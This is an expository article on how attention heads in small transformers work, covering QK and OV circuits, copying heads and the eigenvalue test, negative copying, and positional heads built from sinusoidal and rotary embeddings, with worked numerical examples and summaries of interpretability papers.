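# Copying heads and positional heads in small transformers

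## What does a transformer with one attention layer compute?

A transformer is a neural network that takes text as input, split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Almost all current language models are transformers. Their characteristic component is the attention head, which carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In small transformers, and to some extent in large ones, many heads follow a rule simple enough to state in one sentence. A copying head raises the probability of whichever token it attends to. A positional head attends based on distance, for example always to the previous token, almost regardless of what that token is.

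These rules are easiest to see in a model that has one layer of attention heads and nothing else between input and output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, set out a way to describe such models mathematically that later work has mostly kept. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to recover a network's algorithm from its weights, roughly as a programmer might decompile a binary. Most of the paper's models had 12 heads per layer, and all could take in 2,048 tokens at a time.

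### From tokens to logits

Each model here has a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The vector $t_i$ represents the token at position $i$ and has one entry per vocabulary item: a 1 for that token and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix $W_E$ maps $t_i$ to a shorter vector, $W_E t_i$, with $d_{model}$ entries (768 in the 12-head models). At the end of the network, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ maps a vector of that length to one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

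With no attention layer, the model's logits would be $W_U W_E t_i$. They depend only on the current token, so the best such a model can do is learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. For example, it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The same product appears in every larger transformer as the direct path, the route from the current token to the logits that bypasses attention. Elhage and colleagues point out that once heads are present, they predict part of the bigram frequencies and the direct path fills in the remainder, so $W_U W_E$ can't be read as a table of those frequencies.

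### What a head adds

A head does two things, and two separate sets of weights control them. The first is to decide how much each earlier token counts. Call the current position $i$ the destination and an earlier position $j$ a source. Attention here is causal, which means that $j$ may be the current position or any before it but never a later one (a model that could see the next token would have nothing to predict). The head gives each source a score:

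$$s^h_{ij} = \frac{t_i^T \, W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E \, t_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}, \qquad W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^T W_K^h$$

The superscript $h$ identifies the head, and $T$ marks a transpose. The query matrix $W_Q^h$ reduces the destination's embedding to $d_{head}$ numbers (64 here), the key matrix $W_K^h$ does the same for the source, and the score is the dot product of the two results. The divisor only keeps the scores to a moderate size, and Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their notation. The product $W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E$, called the QK circuit, is a table with a row for every possible destination token and a column for every possible source token. For each destination, softmax turns the scores of the available sources into attention weights $A^h_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to 1.

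The second job is to turn an attended token into a change in the logits. A value matrix $W_V^h$ compresses the source's embedding to 64 numbers, an output matrix $W_O^h$ expands them again, and their product is $W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^h$. Put the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other, and $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ is again a table of vocabulary by vocabulary. It lists how much each source token, if it received all of the head's attention, would add to the logit of each possible next token. This is the OV circuit. (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) defines the same two circuits but treats vectors as rows, so its products run in the opposite order.)

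To get the whole model, start with the vector $W_E t_i$ at position $i$, let every head add its output to it, and multiply the sum by $W_U$. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E \, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij} \; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E \, t_j$$

The first term is the direct path, and each of the others corresponds to one head and one source token. Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as concatenating the outputs of all heads and multiplying the result by one large matrix. This is equivalent, because splitting that matrix into one block per head gives exactly the sum above. The layer adds the heads' contributions together, and no head takes another head's output as input.

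The equation omits a few parts of real models. Constant offsets (biases) can be folded into the weights. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step that keeps training stable, can mostly be folded in too, except for a scale factor that varies from one text to another. Designers must also choose how to give the model information about position. Elhage and colleagues added position vectors immediately before the query and key matrices, so in their models position affects the logits only through the attention weights.

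### One head by hand

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, *cat*, *dog*, *saw* and *the*, and the text is *cat saw the*. The destination is the last token, *the*. Suppose also that the QK circuit gives *cat* a score of 3, *saw* a score of 1 and *the* itself a score of 0. The exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which total 23.80, so the attention weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. *Cat* scores 2 more than *saw* and gets about seven times as much attention. Adding 10 to all three scores would give the same weights.

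The OV circuit and the direct path then need some numbers, invented here for the purpose. Each column below is a candidate next token.

| | *cat* | *dog* | *saw* | *the* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV effect of source *cat* (weight 0.84) | +4 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| OV effect of source *saw* (weight 0.11) | 0 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| OV effect of source *the* (weight 0.04) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Head's total contribution | 3.38 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
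| Direct path from *the* | 1.00 | 1.50 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| Final logits | 4.38 | 2.34 | −0.66 | −1.92 |

The head's entry for *cat* is 0.84 × 4, since the other two sources add nothing to it. The direct path alone would make *dog* the most likely next token at 58%, with *cat* at 35%. Adding the head's contribution raises *cat* to 88% and lowers *dog* to 12%, because *cat* appeared earlier in the text.

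### Freezing the attention pattern

Everything in the logit equation is a fixed matrix except $A^h_{ij}$, which depends on the text, first through a product of two tokens' embeddings and then through softmax. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment to hold this term fixed. We run the model once on a text and record every head's attention weights, then run it again using the recorded weights instead of computing new ones. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, a sum of separate terms, one from each position.

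If the second run of the worked example replaces the first token, *cat*, with *dog*, and the OV effect of *dog* is +4 on *dog* and +1 on *cat*, then the logit of *dog* rises by 0.84 × 3, or about 2.5, and the logit of *cat* falls by the same amount. The contributions of *saw* and *the* don't change. In an ordinary run, where the attention weights aren't held fixed, the replacement would also change the first score and, through softmax, all three weights.

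So studying a head means asking what it does given where it attends, which is linear and comparatively easy, and why it attends there. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call freezing attention patterns a standard approach, and they used it on a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. This approach leaves the second question unanswered. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, their method traced the answer "B" only as far as the token "B" in the list of options. That is correct but nearly useless, because it doesn't explain why the heads attended to B rather than to A or C. To explain this, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, broke the attention scores into products of one property of the destination and one of the source. This works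 because a score, before softmax, is linear in each of the two separately. They found that these heads favoured positions that carried an internal "correct answer" signal.

In a one-layer model, the QK and OV circuits can both be read directly from the weights. The QK circuit links a destination token to a source token, and the OV circuit links the source to a next token. Elhage and colleagues call this three-token combination a skip-trigram, a pattern "source ... destination, next token" in which an earlier token and the current token together change the logit of the next. The toy head above contains "*cat* ... *the*, *cat*", with a QK entry of 3 and an OV entry of +4. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) gives a more natural example, "Vancouver ... speaks, English", and explains that this reading is cleanest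 in a first layer because each input vector there corresponds to exactly one token. Heads in later layers receive what earlier heads have written. This lets a deeper model build things like induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

On this view, a one-layer attention-only model is a bigram table plus a large collection of skip-trigrams, and one can look for the interesting skip-trigrams by searching the QK and OV tables for large entries. However, adding the same amount to every score in a row of the QK table changes nothing after softmax, so entries for different destination tokens are not comparable. A head may also have a zero where one would expect a strong link, because another head already makes that link. Finally, the attention weights in a row must sum to 1, so a source token's influence depends on which other tokens are present,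 which a list of separate skip-trigrams cannot express.

The tables are also enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each has 2.5 billion entries, and a single head can in principle affect 125 trillion skip-trigrams. It does so with about 200,000 weights of its own, plus the embedding and unembedding matrices that all heads share, so the entries cannot vary independently. The algorithm is no longer mysterious, but nobody could hold all of it in their head. Elhage and colleagues compare this kind of understanding to having a large database and knowing what a query to it means.

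### A trained model small enough to read

With a smaller vocabulary, one can read the tables completely. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer, single-head models to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each number is a token, so the QK and OV tables have 4,096 entries each. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

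The models learned to attend to the largest number and copy it. In the QK table, the score rose by about 1.24 for each step up in the source number, whatever the destination token, so a number received about 3.4 times the attention of the one just below it. A number three above the runner-up therefore received around 40 times as much. The OV table copied the attended number by putting its logit about 22 above the others on average. The direct path contributed almost nothing. The models had position vectors that could affect every part of the equation, but accuracy did not drop when Gross and colleagues deleted the positional part of the QK circuit.

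Gross and colleagues tested this kind of explanation unusually strictly, by using it to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A proof that treated the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path separately took about $2^{25}$, some four million times fewer, and still guaranteed 95.3% accuracy on average. Shorter proofs, which relied on simplified descriptions of the tables, guaranteed only 60 to 70% at best, because those descriptions left out small irregularities. Each irregularity is harmless in practice, but a proof has to assume the worst case, in which their effects all add up. So even in a model this small, the one-line summary of what each circuit contains is an approximation, although the split into circuits is exact.

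### Why there are no feed-forward layers

In a standard transformer, a feed-forward layer follows each attention layer. It works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function (here GeLU) to each of the resulting numbers, called neurons, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Elhage and colleagues multiply out the paths from the tokens to a neuron's input and from the neuron's output to the logits. A path through an attention head can also be multiplied out if the attention pattern is held fixed, but a path through a neuron cannot, because the function is nonlinear. One therefore needs to know what the individual neurons represent.

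They left out the feed-forward layers mainly because, they say, they had tried to work out what these layers compute and made much less progress than with heads. They call the omission a major weakness, and it is, because feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Later researchers have found ways around the problem but have not fully solved it. Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the feed-forward layers, made of components that are easier to interpret and only occasionally active. In an 18-layer test model, the version with the substitute chose the same next token as the original about half the time.

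### Templates

Nobody can take in billions of table entries, so researchers describe heads with shorter rules called templates, which state where a head attends and what it does to the logits. In a copying template, the head attends to an earlier token that could plausibly come next and raises that token's logit. A previous-token head puts most of its attention on the preceding position, whatever token is there. Some heads attend to BOS, the marker at the start of a text, when nothing else in the context matches, and then add almost nothing to the logits.

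The last of these patterns, attending to the BOS marker, arises because attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to attend somewhere even when its function does not apply. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gives this as the common interpretation. Elhage and colleagues observed that the vectors heads pick up from such positions are small, so they have little effect on the output. The pattern can also develop without the marker. In the experiments of *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), models that had always seen BOS at the start of their training texts lost the pattern when the marker was missing, while models trained without it attended to the first token instead, whatever it was, though a little less strongly.

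In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write short Python programs to imitate the attention patterns of individual heads. For a substantial fraction of the heads in the 12-layer GPT-2, the best-fitting program put most of its attention on the first token. They warn that this category is coarse and may hide real differences in how those heads treat the other tokens. The programs also cover only the QK half of a template, so they can't distinguish between two heads that both attend one token back when one raises that token's logit and the other lowers it.

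## What makes a head a copying head?

A copying head depends on both of its circuits. In its OV circuit, each source token raises its own logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. In its QK circuit, the current token gives high scores only to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. A word that has appeared once therefore becomes likelier to appear again, but only in places where it would fit. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models devote an enormous share of their capacity to this. They call it a very primitive form of in-context learning, since the predictions adapt to the text while the weights stay fixed. (Some theory papers, such as *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), use "copy head" for something else, a head that attends one position back.)

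The OV half isn't enough by itself. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on sequences in which one name appears twice and another appears once, and the right answer is the name that appears once. In a model with a single head, each name strongly raised its own logit and slightly lowered the other's, as a copying circuit should. But the final token attended almost equally to everything before it, so the model gave each name a probability of about 50%.

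### Apostrophes and headings

One of Elhage and colleagues' examples is the source token "perfect". Destination tokens such as "are", "looks" and "is" attend to it, and it raises the logit of "perfect" most, followed by "super", "absolute" and "pure". The numerical rows below are from the weight tables that accompany the paper, and cover the first head of a 32-head model in Transformer Circuits Thread's *Attention heads dump (n_head=32, d_head=128)*. A script selected the published rows, favouring large entries and, slightly, common tokens.

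| Source token | Some destinations that score it highly | Next tokens it raises most |
|---|---|---|
| ’ (curly apostrophe) | didn (110.75), doesn (110.38), don (100.19) | ’ (65.81), opening ‘ (55.75), opening “ (50.69) |
| ' (straight apostrophe) | didn (115.38), doesn (111.38), don (101.19) | ' (65.12), ' after a space (46.84), .' (44.84) |
| `##` (heading mark) | new line (142.75) | `##` (49.41), _ after a space (46.31), `###` (35.84) |

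A bigram table can learn that an apostrophe nearly always follows "didn", but whether it is curly or straight depends on the document, because most texts use one kind throughout. If either kind has already appeared, "didn" can attend to it through this head, which makes that kind more likely to come next. In the third row, the destination is a new line, where headings go.

Each QK number is how far a score exceeds that destination's average, which makes the rows easier to compare, and each OV number is likewise relative to an average. The absolute sizes mean little because the calculation leaves out layer normalisation and its rescaling. This head also does more than copy. A dash with a space before it raises itself by 96.19, but it also raises "colour", "favour", "centre" and "grey" by 16 to 19, presumably because that style of dash is common in British texts.

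### The eigenvalue test

Reading rows one at a time is slow, and a reader may notice only the ones that suggest copying, so one number per head would be better. The OV circuit $M = W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ has a column for each source token and a row for each possible next token. Copying depends on how the outputs of this matrix relate to its inputs, and eigenvalues describe one such relation.

An eigenvector of $M$ is a vector $v$ that the matrix only scales, so $Mv = \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Here $v$ is a weighted mixture of source tokens, and $Mv$ is the change in the logits it would cause. If $\lambda$ is positive, the mixture raises the logits of its own tokens in proportion to their weights, and if $\lambda$ is negative, it lowers them.

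In a vocabulary of *he*, *his*, *she* and *her*, each word might add 1 to the logits of both words of its own gender and subtract 1 from the logits of the other two. The vector $v = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ is then an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4, and the other three eigenvalues are zero. Eigenvectors generally have entries of both signs, as in this example, so it is more accurate to think of two sets of tokens, each promoting its own members and demoting those of the other set. A set can be as broad as all plural words or as narrow as the different capitalisations of one word.

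A real OV table has about 50,000 rows and columns, but all its information passes through the head's 64 value numbers. At most 64 of its eigenvalues can therefore differ from zero. These are also the eigenvalues of the 64-by-64 matrix $W_V^h W_E W_U W_O^h$, so nobody has to write out the large table to find them. The summary statistic is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The score is 1 if every nonzero eigenvalue is positive and −1 if every one is negative. Any complex eigenvalues come in pairs $a \pm bi$. Their imaginary parts cancel in the numerator but add to the magnitudes in the denominator, which pulls the score towards zero. A head with eigenvalues 3, 1 and $-1 \pm i$ scores 2 divided by 6.83, or about 0.29. Adhikari uses the same formula and calls the result the "fraction of positive eigenvalues", but that name is not quite accurate because the score can be negative,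 as it is for one QK circuit in the same study, which scores −0.65.

Judging a head's score requires knowing what an untrained head would score. For a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are equally common and many are complex, so the score should be near zero. The best-understood case is the Ginibre matrix, whose entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution. An OV circuit is a product of several matrices, so the comparison is inexact, but Elhage and colleagues report that the eigenvalues of their randomly initialised OV circuits looked much like those of a Ginibre matrix.

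Many of the trained heads, by contrast, had mostly positive eigenvalues. From a histogram of the scores, Elhage and colleagues concluded that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were "significantly copying". They reached the same conclusion by reading the expanded tables. This second check matters because the score measures only the OV half of the template and can be wrong even there.

### A perfect score without copying

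Consider a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and this OV table:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -4 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are the solutions of $\lambda^2 - 4\lambda + 3 = 0$, which are 1 and 3. Both are positive, so the head scores 1, the maximum. But attending to A (the first column) lowers A's own logit by 1 and raises B's by 2. Attending to B (the second column) lowers A's logit by 4 and raises B's by 5, so the head promotes B whichever token it attends to.

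The eigenvectors show how this happens. They are $(2, -1)$, with eigenvalue 1, and $(1, -1)$, with eigenvalue 3. Token A is the vector $(1, 0)$, which equals the first eigenvector minus the second. The table leaves the first unchanged and triples the second, so the result is $(2, -1) - (3, -3) = (-1, 2)$. Each eigenvector reinforces itself, but A is the difference between them, and the one being subtracted grows faster. This can't happen when the eigenvectors are at right angles, but here the angle between them is only about 18 degrees.

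Only differences between logits matter, so the −1 has no meaning on its own. Subtracting each column's average accounts for this. The first column becomes $(-1.5, 1.5)$ and the second $(-4.5, 4.5)$, the eigenvalues become 0 and 3, and the score is still 1.

*Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (2023) wrongly infers that a copying OV matrix must be symmetric and positive definite because its eigenvalues are real and positive. The matrix above has positive eigenvalues but isn't symmetric, and nothing in training forces an OV table to be symmetric. If the inference were valid, the eigenvalue test would prove copying for every token, since all the diagonal entries of a symmetric positive definite matrix are positive.

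Elhage and colleagues were aware of the problem and say that a matrix with positive eigenvalues is in some sense "copying on average". The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, and the diagonal of $M$ lists each token's effect on its own logit. A positive score therefore means that tokens raise their own logits on average, with all tokens counted equally, though individual tokens may lower theirs.

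They do so in trained models too. The forum post *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character* computed the score for all 24 heads of a small character-level transformer trained on texts by Nietzsche. One head scored 0.615, and the next highest scored 0.35. When the top head attended to a quotation mark or an opening bracket, it raised the logit of the same character, but when it attended to a closing bracket, it lowered the logit of that bracket. Attending to an opening bracket also raised the logit of the closing one, which suggested that the head might be tracking brackets. But on a handful of hand-written sentences, it attended to the most recent bracket whether or not that bracket still needed a match.

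More importantly, the attention patterns showed that this was an induction head. Such a head copies what it attends to, just as a copying head does, and differs only in how it chooses where to attend. No statistic computed from the OV circuit alone can separate the two. (The model also has six layers, so this head reads what earlier layers have written as well as the original characters, and an OV table built from the characters alone describes only part of what it does.)

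### Other measures, and looser copying

Elhage and colleagues discuss several alternatives. One is to look at the diagonal of the OV table, which was strongly positive in the heads they examined. Another is to sum the diagonal to get the trace. A third is to measure how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. This test can be loosened to require only that the token be among the top few, so that a variant with a capital letter or a leading space doesn't count against it. These measures give different results on the two-token example. The trace is 4, which suggests copying, but the diagonal entries are −1 and 5, and only one of the two tokens raises its own logit more than the other's.

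The measures also respond differently to changes that don't affect the model's behaviour. Adding 10 to every entry in A's column leaves all probabilities unchanged, but it raises A's diagonal entry to +9 and the trace to 14. Diagonals and traces are therefore only comparable after some fixed normalisation, such as subtracting column averages. The count of tokens that raise themselves most doesn't have this problem, because the order within a column stays the same, but it ignores how large the effects are. The eigenvalue score also ignores size in a way, since multiplying all of a head's OV weights by ten leaves it unchanged, so a head can score 1 and still have little effect on the output.

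Elhage and colleagues think none of these measures fully captures what it means for a matrix to mainly copy. They kept the eigenvalue score because it agreed with the other measures and with what they saw by eye. This is a reasonable choice for sorting heads, but it leaves open what should count as copying.

Many heads raise a family of related tokens along with the one they attend to. In the 32-head model, "!" raises itself by 124.81, "!!" by 84.81 and "!!!" by 76.94. Some of this spreading is unavoidable, because a table that copied each of 50,000 tokens without affecting any others would need 50,000 nonzero eigenvalues, and a head with 64 value dimensions has at most 64. Each token can still raise itself most, but tokens with similar embeddings will also raise one another.

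In other heads the attended token isn't even the main beneficiary. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Attention heads dump (n_head=12, d_head=64 (a))* lists, for a smaller model, a head whose most typical destinations are "and", "or" and "&". When one of these attends to an earlier word, the head promotes a natural partner for that word:

| Source token | Token it raises most | Effect on its own logit |
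|---|---|---|
| eating | drinking (3.42) | 2.16 |
| increase | decrease (2.93) | 1.79 |
| good | bad (2.80) | 1.78 |
| rising | falling (3.36) | 1.78 |
| back | forth (3.81) | 1.38 |

This helps because "eating and drinking" is a much more common phrase than "eating and eating". All five words still raise themselves, so the diagonal suggests copying on these rows. But each word raises some other token more, so all five fail the strictest test. They pass if the test accepts any token among its own twenty most-raised tokens. Whether this head copies depends on the definition, and it is probably more informative to say that it promotes words of the same kind.

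The next head in the same model is a much stricter copier, though of fragments. Tokenisers break rare characters into the bytes in which computers store them, and the letter Ö, for example, consists of the bytes C3 and 96. In this head, the byte 96 gets attention from C3 and other bytes that can open such a character, and it raises itself by 4.32, well ahead of the runner-up at 2.59. An earlier Ö therefore makes it likelier that the next character to begin with C3 will also be an Ö. (Elhage and colleagues found heads that do something similar for words that the tokeniser has split in two.)

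The loosest cases of copying come from models slightly larger than the ones in Elhage and colleagues' paper. In those larger models, they often saw heads that copied some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which would help a model choose the right pronoun or verb form. Such a head may never raise the exact word it attends to above all others. The table of *he*, *his*, *she* and *her* is a small example, since attending to *he* raises *he* and *his* equally. The table's eigenvalue score is 1, so it counts as copying under the test. Elhage and colleagues would apparently agree, since they describe these heads as copying "in some very meaningful sense".

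### Negative copying

A negative copying head lowers the logit of a token when it attends to that token. The diagonal entries of its OV circuit are mostly negative, and its eigenvalue score lies towards −1. In the worked example of the previous section, the head put 0.84 of its attention on *cat* and raised the probability of *cat* from 35% to 88%. If the OV effect of *cat* on itself were −4 instead of +4, with the attention pattern and everything else unchanged, the probability of *cat* would fall below 1% and that of *dog* would rise to 93%.

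A score of −1 needs the same caution as a score of 1. Reversing all the signs in the two-token table gives eigenvalues of −1 and −3, and so a score of −1, but A now raises its own logit. Negative eigenvalues may also have little to do with predicting a particular word. In models with several layers, Elhage and colleagues noticed heads with large negative eigenvalues that mostly attend to the current token. They suggested as a possibility that these heads erase information written by earlier layers to make room for more.

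Heads can also fall between the two templates. With a second head, Adhikari's small name-predicting model solved the task perfectly. The OV circuit of one head scored 1. The other scored 0.55, with half its eigenvalues positive and the other half complex with negative real parts. Adhikari interprets this head as partly copying a name and partly subtracting the other one. A single label, or the score without the eigenvalues, would hide that mixture. The vocabulary has only eight tokens, so the tables are small enough to inspect directly. But Adhikari trained the models on only two fixed patterns of names, so the scores provide little evidence about how common such mixed heads are in ordinary language models.

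### Copying in later experiments

A head may copy only part of the vocabulary. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) followed a two-head model as it learned to sort lists. After an initial period of rapid learning, both heads had OV tables with a clear diagonal, and the ranges of tokens they copied partly overlapped. Later in training, the heads divided the vocabulary between them, each copying its own contiguous ranges. For such a head, the average over the whole diagonal would understate how well it copies the tokens in its own ranges and would not show which tokens those are.

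Other researchers test heads by changing their inputs instead of reading their weights. If a head copies a name, replacing the name at the position it attends to should change the name it promotes. A head that only detects that some name has occurred twice would not respond this way. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses this criterion to identify copying heads, and tests it in language models of several sizes by replacing the value that a head reads from the source position. The paper also reports a descriptive score for how far a head's OV circuit turns the attended name into a prediction of the same name, which is 0.674 for L5H9, a head in roughly the sixth layer. It bases its causal claim on the interventions, however, because a head's output can look like a copy without driving the model's behaviour.

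*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) also measures copying by intervention, in larger models such as Llama-2-7b, and distinguishes copying a token from copying a whole word. It gives each head one score for its effect on the next token of a repeated random sequence and another for its effect on the later tokens of a multi-token word. Its example is "windowpane", which the tokeniser splits into "window", "p" and "ane". When the phrase "the windowpane" repeats and the model reaches the second "the", heads with high token-copying scores attend to the earlier "window", and heads with high word-copying scores attend to the earlier "ane", at the end of the word. Both kinds are induction heads, which need more than one layer.

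## How does a head attend to a fixed relative position?

Positional heads, such as previous-token heads, attend to tokens based on how far back they are, but a head doesn't receive distance as an input. The QK circuit compares one vector from the destination with one from the source. If those vectors held only token embeddings, a *the* three places back would get the same score as one thirty places back. Each vector therefore has to carry information about its position, and the weights have to turn the two positions into a score that depends on the difference between them.

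### A rotation in the QK circuit

Sines and cosines make this possible. Give position $i$ the vector $p_i = (\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$. It works like a clock hand that turns by $\omega$ radians with every token (a full turn is $2\pi$, or about 6.28 radians). The dot product of the hands at positions $i$ and $j$ is $\cos(\omega(i-j))$, which is largest when they point the same way, so with no further processing the current token scores highest. To look $k$ tokens back, the QK matrix has to turn the source's hand forward by the angle it would cover in $k$ tokens:

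$$R = \begin{pmatrix} \cos \omega k & -\sin \omega k \\ \sin \omega k & \cos \omega k \end{pmatrix}, \qquad p_i^T R \, p_j = \cos(\omega(i-j-k))$$

After the rotation, the positional vector for $j$ points in the same direction as the one for $j+k$, so it lines up with the vector for the destination position $i$ when $i = j + k$. This alignment depends only on the offset $i - j$, so the head uses the same weights to attend $k$ tokens back from the tenth token and from the thousandth.

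A previous-token head needs $k = 1$. The size of the weights sets a multiplier on the scores. The table below uses $\omega = 1$ and a multiplier of 10.

| Tokens back | Score | Attention relative to the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 5.40 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.40 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 9.60 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 9.07 | 0.40 |
| 45 | 9.998 | 0.998 |

The previous token gets about 99 times as much attention as each of its neighbours. But the angle keeps increasing with distance, and six tokens further back it is almost a full circle, so the token seven back scores 9.6 and gets two thirds as much attention as the previous token. The token 45 back gets almost as much as the previous token, because 44 radians is very nearly seven full turns.

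A lower frequency repeats less often, but it gives neighbouring tokens nearly equal attention. At $\omega = 0.1$ the first repeat is about 63 tokens away, and the previous token gets only 5% more attention than the tokens on either side of it. A head can solve this problem by combining frequencies, as a clock combines hands. If half the multiplier goes to $\omega = 1$ and half to $\omega = 0.5$, the score of the token seven back drops from 9.6 to −0.15, because the $\omega = 0.5$ term is near its minimum there. The nearest token that scores almost as high as the previous token is now fourteen back, at 9.42. The previous token's advantage over its immediate neighbours also shrinks, to about 18 to 1, but larger weights would restore it. Adding more frequencies pushes the false peaks further away.

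Elhage and colleagues' models add position vectors to the embeddings, so the attention score expands into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. In a positional head, the last part dominates. By contrast, the small models from the first section that pick the largest of four numbers lost no accuracy without the positional part.

### Rotary embeddings

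Many current language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, don't add position vectors at all. They use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which build the clock hands into the attention calculation. Each head splits its query and key vectors into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in the plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $m$ turns by $g_m$ radians per token. Designers set these frequencies before training, and in the usual scheme they fall in equal ratios from 1 to roughly 1/10,000. The score becomes

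$$s_{ij} = \sum_m |q_i^{(m)}| \, |k_j^{(m)}| \, \cos\big(g_m (i-j) - \varphi_m\big)$$

where $q_i^{(m)}$ and $k_j^{(m)}$ are the $m$-th pairs of the query and the key, the bars denote their lengths, and $\varphi_m$ is the angle from the query's pair to the key's before any rotation. If the weights make $\varphi_m$ equal to $k g_m$ for every pair, all the cosines peak together at $k$ tokens back. If in addition the lengths and angles are the same for every token, the score depends on distance alone.

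RoPE attention scores need not decay as tokens get further apart. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) shows that for any nonzero query and any chosen distance, there is a key whose score is highest at exactly that distance. It also shows that when queries and keys are drawn at random from a normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance. The inventors of RoPE argued that it helps because scores decay with distance, but they found that decay because they started from queries and keys that already point the same way.

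The formula also explains a problem with extending a trained model's context, which engineers often do by lowering its rotary frequencies. The angles $\varphi_m$ come from the learned weights and don't change, so the peak moves further back. A pair with a frequency of 1 and an angle of 1 peaks one token back, but at a quarter of that frequency it peaks four tokens back. In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe this drift in heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, and propose letting each head learn its own frequencies. They also trained a one-layer, single-head model to report whether a marked token lay inside a window of positions. The head used lower frequencies for wider windows, and with the standard frequencies it barely used most of its dimensions.

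### Positional heads in trained models

Barbero and colleagues measured the lengths of the query and key pairs in Gemma 7B, averaged over ten Shakespeare quotations, to see which frequencies a trained model relies on. The product of a pair's query and key lengths limits how much it can contribute to a score. Most of the length was in the low-frequency pairs, which barely rotate within an ordinary text and so can compare tokens by content with little interference from position.

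Two of the 16 heads in the first layer, a previous-token head and a diagonal head (in which each token attends to itself), stood out for their use of high frequencies. A diagonal head in the last layer also relied mostly on the very highest frequencies, and Barbero and colleagues found that high-frequency use was a remarkably consistent way to identify positional heads. This agrees with the arithmetic above, since a pair that turns by a full radian per token separates neighbouring tokens at once, while the slowest pair takes about 10,000 tokens to turn that far. Barbero and colleagues report similar results for Llama 3.1 8B. The purpose of the diagonal heads is unclear, since each token already has a path to the output that bypasses attention, and they wonder whether the pattern is a sort of training "bug".

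Gemma 7B also has a head that combines position with content. It attends to the immediately preceding token if that token is an apostrophe, as it does from the "m" of "I'm", and otherwise to the BOS token. The high frequencies pick out the previous position. Barbero and colleagues believe that a band of low frequencies handles the fallback to BOS.

Some heads attend to fixed offsets other than zero and one. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, searched Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for heads whose attention, drawn as a grid, forms a line parallel to the diagonal. They counted a head if it gave an average of at least 0.1 of its attention to one offset in prompts of 6,000 tokens. All three models had such heads, with offsets below five. With a lower threshold, faint lines also appeared at offsets above 1,000, where the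 average attention was around 0.001. Even 0.1 is a lenient cutoff for calling a head positional, because the other 90% of its attention could be anywhere, but it is far above what uniform attention over thousands of tokens would give.

Their best evidence that content plays little part comes from prompts made of random tokens. On these, most of the heads gave their offset more than half as much attention as on the original prompts, and generally a similar amount or more. This is because the queries and keys, before rotation, were almost the same for every token. In each model, a single direction accounted for over 90% of either the queries or the keys in these heads, measured by squared length and averaged across heads. The lengths and angles in the rotary formula are therefore nearly constant, so only the cosines distinguish one source from another. High and medium frequencies contributed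 most to the peaks.

In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, this uniformity is possible because all token embeddings share a common component, which the query and key weights of these heads pick out. In Qwen, Cheng and colleagues attribute it to large constant offsets added to the queries and keys. They conclude that the pattern is intrinsic to the architecture, but the random-token test is not enough to show this, since other heads in the same models have the same architecture and no such line. The test shows that the pattern belongs to the trained weights of particular heads and depends little on the text.

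### What a single head can and cannot do
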